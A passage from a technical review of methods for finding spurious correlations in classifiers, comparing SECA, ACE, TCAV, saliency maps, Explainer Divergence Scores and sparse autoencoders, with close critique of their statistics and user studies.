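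| Half white date; half yellow date and time | Half yellow date; half white date and time | yellow hour (0.60), white hour (0.52) |

SECA found all four biases. The classifiers had probably learned these biases, since their accuracy on new images with the same kinds of stamp was at least 98.98%, compared with 76% for the ordinary pedestrian classifier.

V depends on how common a concept is as well as on how well it separates the labels, so the lower scores in the last two rows do not mean that SECA nearly missed those biases. For example, the combination of city and hour occurs in half the images of women and none of the images of men. Even with perfect annotation, its V could reach only about 0.58.

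These two datasets also show why combinations matter. In the third, the city and the hour are each equally common among men and women, so neither alone helps predict the label. The search Balayn and colleagues describe forms pairs only from concepts that pass the test individually, so in a perfectly balanced dataset it would usually discard both concepts before trying the pair. Soilis's version tests combinations directly, without this filter.

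In the first dataset, the saliency maps for images of women often missed the date and highlighted the place where the time would have been on an image of a man. The classifier had apparently learned to check whether a time was present. Annotators could not describe a time that wasn't there, but the column "NOT hour" recorded its absence. That column has the same score as "hour" because it is the same column with the 0s and 1s swapped.

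Balayn and colleagues planted another bias by selecting pedestrian images so that all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away. SECA's results shifted from hairstyle towards features visible from only one side, such as necks and cheeks for men. For the fish task, they trained a classifier further on just the three classes, expecting it to rely more on the background. SECA then listed water for sharks, grass and trees for tench, and plates for lobsters.

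The fish result is less clear than the others. Balayn and colleagues write that the background concepts were not relevant before the extra training, but in their results water scored about 0.6 before and 0.7 after. White plates scored 0.31 before, and plates scored 0.35 after. Only grass and trees were new to the list. The extra training may have changed the classifier less than they expected, and there is no independent measure of how much it relied on the background.

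SECA gave similar results for the two architectures, which shared seven of their top ten fish concepts. Shark fins and tench heads ranked higher for Inception V3 than for VGG16.

### The comparison with ACE

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, which also searches for concepts but returns groups of image patches without names. They named a group only if they could recognise the same concept in at least five of its ten patches. Most of the names were colours or vague lists of alternatives, such as "grey road or car side or car inside". For the fish classifier with extra training, the only names were "white or light grey" and "white or beige". These may have been plates, but a developer would have had to guess.

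Ghorbani and colleagues had found that people could easily recognise which patches belonged together in ACE's groups. The classifiers may partly explain the poorer results here. Soilis noticed that many weights in the pedestrian network were zero, probably because a network designed for 1,000 classes now had to separate only two. He suggests that this left ACE with less information for grouping patches. The judges were also SECA's designers, and they had already annotated images for their own system when they named ACE's groups.

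ACE also differs from SECA in that it identifies concepts that raise the ambulance score, while SECA identifies concepts that separate ambulances from vans. ACE gave "black" the highest possible importance score for ambulances. Annotators had recorded black in 83% of ambulance images, but also in 75% of van images, so SECA gave it a V of only 0.09. If a classifier relies on wheels to recognise both classes, wheels will be missing from SECA's ranking, but a separate count of how often each concept occurs in each class can reveal them.

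### How many images are enough

To find out how much annotation SECA needs, the researchers annotated 800 images per task. They treated SECA's results on 400 of them as correct and tried to reproduce those results with smaller samples from the other 400, repeating the procedure ten times. Recall is the proportion of the concepts found in the first 400 images that the smaller sample also finds.

| Strength of association | Images needed |
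|---|---|
| V above 0.4 | 100 for nearly all concepts |
| V above 0.2 | 200 for a recall of at least 0.9; 300 for nearly 1 |
| V of 0.2 or less | Not reliable even with 400 |

Because SECA supplies both the results and the reference, this experiment measures repeatability. A concept that the saliency maps always miss would be absent from both. But the two sets of images do not overlap, so the experiment is good evidence that the high-ranking concepts did not rank high just because of which images were sampled. Their exact scores are less stable. In four analyses of the same pedestrian classifier, each using 300 images, Soilis reports scores for "short" from 0.37 to 0.52.

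Larger samples produced more wrong concepts with a V of 0.2 or less, because the V needed for significance falls as the sample grows. With two classes, a concept passes at p < 0.05 when χ² is above 3.84, which means V is above √(3.84/N). That threshold is 0.196 with 100 images, so hardly any concept below 0.2 can pass. With 300 images it is 0.11, and many weak associations pass. Soilis saw these errors increase from about 100 images in the two-class tasks and about 150 in the three-class fish task. With three classes, χ² has to exceed 5.99, so the threshold for V at 150 images is √(5.99/150), which is also about 0.2.

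### Chance results in a large table

The pedestrian table has 78 single concepts, 300 images and two classes. If no concept were related to the label, about 78 × 0.05 = 3.9 would still pass at p < 0.05. SECA does not correct for this, but Balayn and colleagues report only concepts with a V of at least 0.2. With 300 images, a V of 0.2 gives χ² = 300 × 0.2² = 12 and a p-value of about 0.0005. A Bonferroni correction for 78 tests would require a p-value below 0.05/78, or about 0.00064, so the cut-off is about as strict as the correction.

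This match is partly luck, because Soilis chose 0.2 after seeing that concepts below it were rare and varied from sample to sample, not by counting tests. It holds only for about 300 images and 78 tests, and combinations add many more tests. Soilis gives the number of columns for each version of the pedestrian table, so readers can calculate how many results to expect by chance.

| What the search includes | Columns | Chance results at p < 0.05 | Chance results at V ≥ 0.2 | V needed after Bonferroni correction |
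|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects and attributes | 78 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Also objects with their attributes, such as "long hair" | 273 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Also combinations within an image | 1,265 | 63 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Also absences | 3,932 | 197 | 2.1 | 0.25 |

If nothing were associated with the label, the full search would produce nearly 200 chance results with p < 0.05 as the only criterion. The cut-off at 0.2 reduces this to about two, and raising it to 0.25 would give the full search the same protection against chance results that 0.2 gives for single concepts. The planted biases have scores from 0.45 to 0.96, far above both cut-offs.

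The significance of a weaker concept can depend on whether the user suspected it before seeing any results. In Soilis's analysis of the ordinary pedestrian classifier, "neck" had a V of 0.21 for men, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. That is strong evidence for an auditor who suspected necks beforehand and ran one test. It remains significant after correcting for 78 tests, but not for 273. A developer who found "neck" among the 273 should test it on new images. SECA stores the same number in both cases and does not record whether the user suspected the concept beforehand.

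A pair can also pass the significance test just because one of its members does. Long hair scored 0.50 for women, and long hair together with black hair scored 0.47. The pair is highly significant, but this is no evidence that the classifier combines the two. With the stamps in two colours, by contrast, the yellow hour scored 0.60 even though yellow and the hour were each equally common among men and women. To claim that a combination matters, a user has to show that it predicts the label better than its parts do.

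The χ² calculation is also less accurate for rare columns. Pedestrian combinations occurred in 2.5% of images on average, or about seven or eight out of 300. The expected count per class is therefore below four, when the usual minimum is five. The cut-off removes most of these columns, but it also removes any rare fault. With equal numbers of men and women, a concept found in fewer than 12 of the 300 images cannot reach 0.2, even if they all have the same label.

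### Association and reliance

A high score shows that a concept and a label occur together in the table, which is weaker than showing that the concept caused the label. Using only the bright areas of the maps helps, because the classifier is at least sensitive to something there. But annotators name whole objects. Soilis noticed that the maps sometimes highlighted only part of a person's hair, and the annotators still wrote "long hair" or "short hair". He could not tell whether the classifier was sensitive to length or the annotators had added that idea themselves.

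Neighbouring objects can also get into the table. In the dataset with dates and cities, "coat" was statistically significant, with a V of 0.19, because coats were next to the text and the maps were imprecise. More images would only make such an association more certain. Testing whether the classifier used the coats would require editing the coats or the text and checking whether the classifier's predictions changed, which SECA doesn't do. With the planted stamps, the classifiers' near-perfect accuracy substitutes for this test, but an auditor with an ordinary classifier has no such evidence.

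Users can only run validation queries on concepts the annotators named. If there is no column for sky, the auditor cannot test her suspicion about it. The column could be missing because the photographs contained no sky, because the sky was dark on the saliency maps, or because it was bright but the annotators didn't name it. Only the second reason would suggest that the classifier ignores sky, and she would have to go back to the images to find out which one applies. With TCAV, she can collect examples of any concept, including one that nobody has noticed in the dataset.

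Balayn and colleagues did not compare SECA with TCAV, because TCAV needs the user to supply the concepts. Soilis tried TCAV on long and short hair and found that collecting images for one concept could take an hour, and that a single query about one class took about two hours on ordinary hardware. These are good reasons to leave TCAV out of a comparison of exploratory methods, but without it, SECA's validation queries were not compared with any other method's.

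The experiments also test exploratory queries more thoroughly than validation queries. They show that planted features rank highly in an open search, so a user who asked about those features would get the right answer. They do not measure how often SECA would confirm a mistaken guess, which an auditor who is unsure of a suspicion needs to know. The researchers also did not observe anyone using the system. They themselves judged its output to be clear and useful for debugging, and the same group studied users only later.

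### Who names the concepts

The main annotators were among the work's authors and had planted the biases. Soilis writes that one person annotated each dataset after the two annotators had discussed which features to describe and what to call them. The discussion made the tables consistent, but the annotators' knowledge of the biases weakens the test of exploration, because someone who has stamped times on photographs of men is unlikely to overlook the word "hour".

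Balayn and colleagues ran a fairer test with crowd workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They gave each set of ten images to three workers. A set took 28 minutes on average, so 300 images would require about 42 hours of work, compared with the three to five hours that Soilis reports for a trained annotator. In the fish task, SECA used the workers' descriptions to identify the main background concepts: water, grass, trees, human body parts and plates.

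Agreement was much lower at the finest level of description. There, 48% of the concepts in the crowd's table matched one in the authors' table (precision), and 61% of the authors' concepts appeared in the crowd's (recall). Cramér's V differed by 0.18 on average. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vocabulary. The workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid" where the authors had written "shellfish" and "sauce", and the comparison software did not match these terms. Workers also wrote "boy head", "man head" and "woman head" where the authors had only "human head".

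The results with broader descriptions partly support this explanation. Recall rose to 0.70 at the medium level and 1.0 at the broadest, as expected if the missing concepts were there under other names. But precision rose only to 0.53 and then 0.57. The researchers broadened only their own terms, not the workers', which may have kept precision low. They give examples of mismatched words but no count, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was only about wording.

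Differences in wording also affect what someone using SECA finds. When people use several names for one concept, each name gets its own column, which is rarer and scores lower than a single shared column would, as with the parts of the shark. This alone could push a concept below 0.2. But the workers also used words that the authors had not, such as "dorsal fin" and "caudal fin", so their tables could answer some questions that the authors' could not.

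### Automatic naming

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues considered software too crude to replace the annotators. A leading program for dividing images into objects labeled a whole ambulance as a single object, a bus, which would hide a classifier's reliance on the stripe or the light. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, have since changed this.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar table of images and concepts without human annotators. One model writes a caption for each image, a language model picks out the objects, descriptions and settings, and software merges synonyms such as "television" and "TV". SPELUNKA audits image search rather than classification. For a query such as "person", it compares how often a concept occurs in the top-ranked images with how often it occurs in the whole collection. It uses no saliency maps, and its captions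 describe entire images.

Captions contain mistakes, so Parent and colleagues work out their effect. Suppose the captioning model mentions a concept in a proportion α of the images that contain it and a proportion β of those that do not. On average, then,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

As long as α is greater than β, the observed difference has the right sign but is too small. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a true difference of 8 percentage points appears as 4. SPELUNKA usually reports only differences above 5 points, so it would miss this one.

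The formula assumes that captions are equally accurate for the top-ranked images and the rest. Suppose 40% of the people in each group are smiling, but the captioning model detects 90% of the smiles in the top-ranked images, perhaps because they are better lit, and only 70% in the rest. Smiling will then appear in 36% of the captions for the top-ranked images and 28% of the others, a difference of 8 points even though smiling is equally common in both groups.

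Parent and colleagues also check their findings on a second set of face photographs, which SECA's designers did not do. They looked there for concepts that were significant in the first set, and 14 of 15 differences had the same direction. Some were much smaller in the second set, where the difference for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. This is a proper use of held-out data, and it guards against peculiarities of the first set as well as chance.

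Other researchers name concepts inside the network being explained. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a model whose internal features respond to both words and images, so each feature can be named by the words that activate it most strongly, out of a vocabulary of 98,619. For most features, the top words and top images had closely matching meanings, though one feature mixed the dog rose, a wild plant, with rose hips, the fruit of roses. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) start with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a few active features from a large learned list. They give a vision-language model a blank image, artificially activate one feature, and ask it what it sees. Larger language models gave better names, and combining this method with example images worked best.

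Some of the new work directly tests whether a classifier relies on a concept, which better names alone do not show. Akash, Bhusal and Jones (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, leave the classifier unchanged, as SECA does. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a vision-language model locates them in the images. The researchers then insert or delete concepts to see whether the decision changes. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares how often two concepts are active together with the strength of the connection between them inside the network. This separates concepts that the network uses from those that only accompany the class. The spurious signals it reports include graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

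Researchers are also beginning to use software to judge the named concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) used a language model to classify each concept in an explanation as relevant to the behaviour or not. Many explanations mixed relevant concepts with spurious ones, such as water in images of ships.

Automatic naming has therefore removed most of the labour from SECA's second step for everyday photographs, but the source of the names affects which kind of query they suit. A language model listing concepts for "ambulance" before seeing any images will probably suggest crosses and flashing lights, which are useful for a validation query, but it is unlikely to suggest a date stamp in the corner. A captioning model works from the images, so it could find the stamp, but only if its captions include such details.

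## Experiments in which users did or did not know what to look for

SECA's designers planted biases in classifiers and annotated the images themselves, so they knew what the system should find. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well explanation methods work when the user does not know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a finished classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the classifier relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its X-rays. The tag is a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

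### Planting the signal

The researchers trained classifiers for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading knee arthritis from 0 to 4, and telling ten dog breeds apart. To create a faulty model, they added a signal to the training images of one class, such as the pre-puberty class in the hand task. The signal was a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They call the tag and stripes visible, and the blur non-visible because a person looking at the image is unlikely to notice it.

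They then checked that each model had learned the fault. For a signal and the class j that it accompanies, they define

spurious score = P(model predicts j with the signal added | model did not predict j without it).

A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85. Adding the tag to X-rays that such a model had placed in other age groups would change its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. A model counted as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These scores are better evidence of reliance than SECA's designers had, because they come from changing the image and observing the prediction. But the experiments leave out models with scores between the two cut-offs. A model with a score of 0.4 would also be unsafe in a hospital, and its fault would probably be harder to find.

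### Three measures for three situations

Adebayo and colleagues compare explanations in three ways, each of which imitates a different situation.

| Measure | What it compares | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | A spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The user suspects the tag and looks at tagged images |
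| Cause for concern | A spurious and a normal model's explanations of an image without the signal | The user doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images |
| False alarm | A normal and a spurious model's explanations of an image with the signal | The user looks at tagged images, but the model may not rely on the tag |

A high score is good on the first measure and bad on the other two. If the two models' explanations of untagged images look alike, the engineer can't learn about the tag from them.

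The researchers first tested feature attribution methods, which score each pixel and usually present the result as a saliency map. They measured how alike two maps look with the structural similarity index (SSIM), treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the average scores in the hand task. The first three methods are the simple gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The last of these adds up gradients as an all-black image gradually turns into the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network.

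| Measure | Tag: first three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: first three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they hardly marked the blur. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best, but it also produced the most similar maps for spurious and normal models. Earlier research had found that methods of this type barely respond to changes in a network's higher layers, which would explain both results.

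Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but the scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. For three of the four methods, the scores are in the range they call weak similarity, so the spurious and normal models' maps of untagged images did differ. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ when only their random starting weights differ. The researchers trained five models of each kind and could have measured this, but they do not report it. Without that baseline, a score of 0.37 could mean that the maps contain a great deal of information about the fault or none.

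Their evidence of false alarms is stronger. They also compared the normal models' maps of tagged images with the ideal explanation for a spurious model. In the dog task, the simple gradient scored 0.76 for models that did not rely on the tag and 0.71 for models that did, so a user who saw the tag light up would have learned almost nothing about whether her model relied on it.

### A newer test of false alarms

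Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined false alarms more closely with classifiers that tell cats from dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The watermark was more common on dogs only in the first set, and classifiers trained on that set learned to associate it with dogs. Their probability of ranking a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both.

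The saliency maps hardly reflected this. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, whichever set the classifier had been trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while the classifier's training set accounted for only 2% or 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the classifier, produced similar pictures.

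Some of the importance these maps gave the watermark may be accurate. A watermark can disturb a classifier that has never seen one, and the classifiers trained on the third set did somewhat worse on test images where watermarks were mostly on dogs. But someone looking for a learned shortcut needs to distinguish that disturbance from an association between watermarks and dogs, and the maps did not show the difference.

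Combining saliency maps from many images may help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the importance of each kind of object over many photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. A less biased model gave more importance to the person than a biased one did, and generally less to rock, water and sea. But a user needs both models to see this difference.

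### Concepts and training images

For concept activation, Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV, which tests concepts the user supplies. A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors examine to judge age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the researchers added the spurious signals as concepts too. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution, and reported whether it found a difference at the 0.05 level instead of giving a similarity score.

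TCAV could reveal that a model relied on the tag or the stripes when these were among the concepts, but it could not do this for the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, since its scores showed that normal models did not rely on the signals. When the researchers compared only the medical concepts, the test found no difference between spurious and normal models. This result is almost inevitable, because TCAV tests each concept separately and a score for the wrist is unlikely to reveal that a model relies on a tag. Finding no difference among a handful of concepts also doesn't prove that there is none.

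Their third type of explanation ranks the training images by influence, an estimate of how much the model's error on a test image would change if a training image counted for more. If the engineer asks about a tagged X-ray and the most influential training images also have tags, she has a clue. For spurious models, the share of top-ranked images with the signal did rise for all three signals, including the blur. But she has to choose a tagged X-ray to ask about. A common check on these rankings counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. Spurious models looked better on this check, because a signal found in only one class gives its images something in common. Newer work on this kind of explanation still starts from a known signal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for a planted patch by inserting it into the test images.

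Adebayo and colleagues' advice to practitioners therefore concerns validation queries. To check for a visible signal, a user should either generate explanations for images that contain it or supply it as a concept, and ask about the class it accompanies.

### The study with 200 people

To test whether these results hold for users, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants assessed dog-breed classifiers using SmoothGrad, TCAV, training images ranked by influence or, in a control condition, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

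| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method helped participants who were not told what to look for, because none led them to reject the spurious models conclusively. Among participants who were told, only those using TCAV rejected the models, and only when the spurious signal was visible.

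The first conclusion depends on what counts as help. Participants who weren't told what to look for gave spurious models a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three explanation methods. The paper marks these results as statistically significant. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, participants who saw explanations were less willing to recommend the spurious models but didn't advise against them. With influence rankings, the normal models also got a 3, so the lower rating wasn't specific to spurious models. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal models still got a 4.

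Telling TCAV users about spurious signals may also have helped them less than their rating of 2 suggests. They rated both the normal and the spurious models one point lower than users who weren't told, so the gap between the two kinds of model was one point in both groups. Going by the medians, the warning made people stricter but no better at telling a faulty model from a sound one. But medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. People who were told about spurious signals but saw no explanations rated the spurious models one point higher than the normal ones, so a one-point difference could easily be noise.

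The study also had no group that saw meaningless explanations, which would have shown whether any extra picture makes people more cautious. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a user study with such a group. Participants had to predict a classifier's decisions, and they did worse with meaningless explanations than with none.

Some newer user studies do not vary what participants know. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives all its participants the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow, then asks them to mark concepts that seem irrelevant. This tests how well people judge a list of concepts when they already expect some to be spurious. An engineer who does not expect spurious concepts might judge the list differently. Blind audits of language models, in which investigators look for a planted behaviour without being told what it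 is, are closer to that engineer's situation.

### Not knowing about the tag and not seeing it

In the cause-for-concern measure, the user has no hypothesis about the tag and no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues treat these as one condition, but an engineer could easily have tagged images without having a hypothesis about the tag. In the hand task, the researchers put the tag on every pre-puberty X-ray in the training set. If the five age groups were equally common, the probability that ten randomly chosen training images include at least one tagged X-ray would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An engineer who looked through the images by class would see the tag on every pre-puberty X-ray.

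When she computes a saliency map for one of those X-rays, she gets the same map as a colleague who suspected the tag all along, because the calculation does not depend on what she believes. The relevant score is therefore the one for known-signal detection, about 0.65, not the one for cause for concern. So these experiments give no reason to think that the map itself would fail to show her a visible signal if the dataset still contains it.

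A user who saw the tag highlighted in a model's map would still need to remove it from some X-rays and see whether the predictions changed, because the tag also lights up in the maps of models that don't rely on it. She would also have to recognise that relying on the tag is a fault. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that relied on markers in hospital X-rays. Faithful explanations presented the markers in exactly the same way as cloudy patches in the lung, so the user had to know that only the patches were signs of disease.

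Some engineers are in the situation that the cause-for-concern measure imitates. An engineer might receive the classifier without its training data and test it on X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use tags. A saliency map can only highlight what is in the picture, so it cannot show her a tag, but a method that constructs its own inputs might. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for text descriptions of images that raise a classifier's score for a class, using only the classifier's output and none of its training data. For "daisy", it found that the classifier focused on background vegetation and not on the shape of the flower. The paper's evidence consists of individual examples, which do not show how often such a search would miss a planted tag.

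### Exploring data that contain the signal

Adebayo and colleagues ran one small test of exploration with contaminated images. ACE, which groups image segments into concepts, can find the tag only if the tag gets its own segment. This happened in 25% of the tagged images they tried, and segmenting the images did not work for the stripes or the blur. They take this as a sign that ACE might miss hidden signals. It is hard to say whether ACE would miss the tag, because a quarter of its usual 50 images would yield about a dozen segments showing the tag, which could be enough to form a group.

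Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran a more complete test in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained classifiers on recordings in which one type of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They then silenced short stretches of each recording to find the parts that most affected the classifier's output. Six audio-language models described those parts, and a language model looked for recurring concepts in the descriptions from 30 recordings per class. Concepts were kept if at least three of the six audio models had produced them. Nobody supplied a hypothesis, but the recordings still contained the accompanying sound.

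Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut, since they did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound. The method identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a user would have to listen to before testing it. The fifth classifier was trained on recordings of dogs together with clocks but did not rely on the clocks, and the method did not list them. This is a useful check against false alarms, but only a single case. The comparison models trained on clean data add little further evidence about false alarms, because Bolaños and colleagues had removed the accompanying sounds from those models' recordings.

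The method also produced concepts that nobody had planted. One clean classifier's list of concepts for applause included "beep", apparently because silencing part of a recording cut the background music short. A user with no hypothesis would have to work out that the explanation method had created the beep.

Other results for visible signals are similar. In a collection of photographs of skin lesions, coloured patches often appear beside harmless lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) generated concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being given the name of any artefact. The search did not identify the patches as the problem, and the researchers used existing labels to choose which concepts to filter on when they removed images with patches.

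Exploration can also depend on prior knowledge. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy, a method that makes a saliency map for every image and groups similar maps. Each group should show one way the classifier reaches its decision. For handwritten zeros, half of them red, the maps formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. With harder images, Delzer and Bender sometimes had to try many combinations of network layer, image processing and grouping method before they got acceptable groups. They could tell when the groups were right because they knew which signal to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could get the same result.

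### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues by asking whether explanations contain any information about an unknown signal, even if people cannot see that information. They replaced the user with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a clean model.

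For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on those of the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest error that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

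lowest error = 1 − D(spurious, clean),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Their classifiers were rarely good enough to reach this limit, so they report accuracy instead.

The images were simple computer-generated shapes, flat or three-dimensional, and the signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals. The "no signal" columns cover images that lack the signal but belong to the class that appeared with it in training.

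| Explanation | Flat shapes: all images | Flat shapes: no signal | 3D shapes: all images | 3D shapes: no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.53–0.65 |

The "no signal" columns reproduce the cause-for-concern situation, but the results are very different. For the three-dimensional shapes, the saliency maps of spurious and clean models had an SSIM of 0.81 to 0.85, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high similarity. The second classifier still told the maps apart almost perfectly, even on images from unrelated classes, where it scored 98% or better. Maps that look similar overall can still have small, consistent differences that SSIM averages out.

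Cardozo and colleagues also show how hard the earlier measures are to interpret. They built an artificial explanation method whose maps were pure noise. It scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, where a perfect method scored 1, but its divergence score was 0.51, correctly marking it as useless. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between random images, so SSIM evidently depends on how researchers prepare the maps. The artificial example shows that the measure can fail, but not that it failed on the X-rays.

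At least for simple shapes, the reply refutes the claim that explanations of untagged images contain no trace of the fault. It is much less useful to the engineer with the knee classifier. The second classifier was trained on 140 models, each labelled as spurious or clean, and the spurious ones all had the same signal as those in the test. The test was therefore a validation query about a fault with many examples in the training data. The scores do not show whether a classifier trained on models that rely on a square would detect one that relies on a stripe.

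The engineer has one model and nothing to compare it with. To train a clean version, she would normally have to remove the tag from the data, which she can do only if she knows about it. She might instead train a second model on X-rays from another hospital, but its explanations would also differ because the patients and equipment did. Even if she could reliably detect that her model used a spurious signal, she would not know what the signal was. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between explanations are often imperceptible to people. They could see no obvious sign of the fault themselves in the saliency maps of three-dimensional shapes from unrelated classes.

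## Sparse autoencoders on known and unknown concepts

An engineer who has one model and doesn't suspect anything in particular needs a list of candidate concepts that she didn't write herself. ACE builds such a list from image segments, and SECA builds one from annotators' words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its list from a model's internal states, without labels, and researchers have mostly applied it to language models. The results look contradictory. SAEs did worse than simple methods in two large benchmarks that supplied the concepts, but other researchers have used SAEs to find concepts that nobody had proposed.

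### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time doesn't reveal the model's concepts. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the model's activations using a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This assumes that any one sentence involves only a few concepts, even though a large collection of text may involve an enormous number.

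An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of D numbers, into a list z of M feature values, where M is usually larger than D. The decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. In a common version,

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training sets the numbers in the W matrices and b vectors. TopK keeps the K largest values and changes the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative values that remain. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, so apart from a constant, x̂ is a sum of at most K directions. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the original and the approximation:

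L = ‖x − x̂‖².

Another version omits TopK and adds λ‖z‖₁ to the loss. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature values, so it pushes most of them to zero.

Training doesn't give the features names. To name one, researchers show a language model some texts in which the feature is strongly active and some in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. They can check the answer by having a language model mark which other texts contain the concept and comparing those marks with the feature's activity. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the resulting names. One feature responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish, and another to people called Katie or Kathryn.

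With a probe, the user starts from the concept. She collects texts with and without it and trains a classifier on the model's activations. The simplest kind, logistic regression, estimates

P(concept present) = σ(w·x + b),

where σ converts any number to a probability and w is a direction, much like TCAV's concept activation vector. A probe needs labelled examples and covers one concept. An SAE needs no labels and covers thousands of concepts, but the one the user wants may not be among them.

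### Probing for 113 given concepts

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should need less data than one that has to find its own direction. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text. Their SAEs had between 16,000 and a million features, and one with 131,000 had an average of 114 active at a time.

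Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the original activations. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

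Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Picking the best of many SAE probes on the test data would have favoured SAEs. They ran this procedure once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

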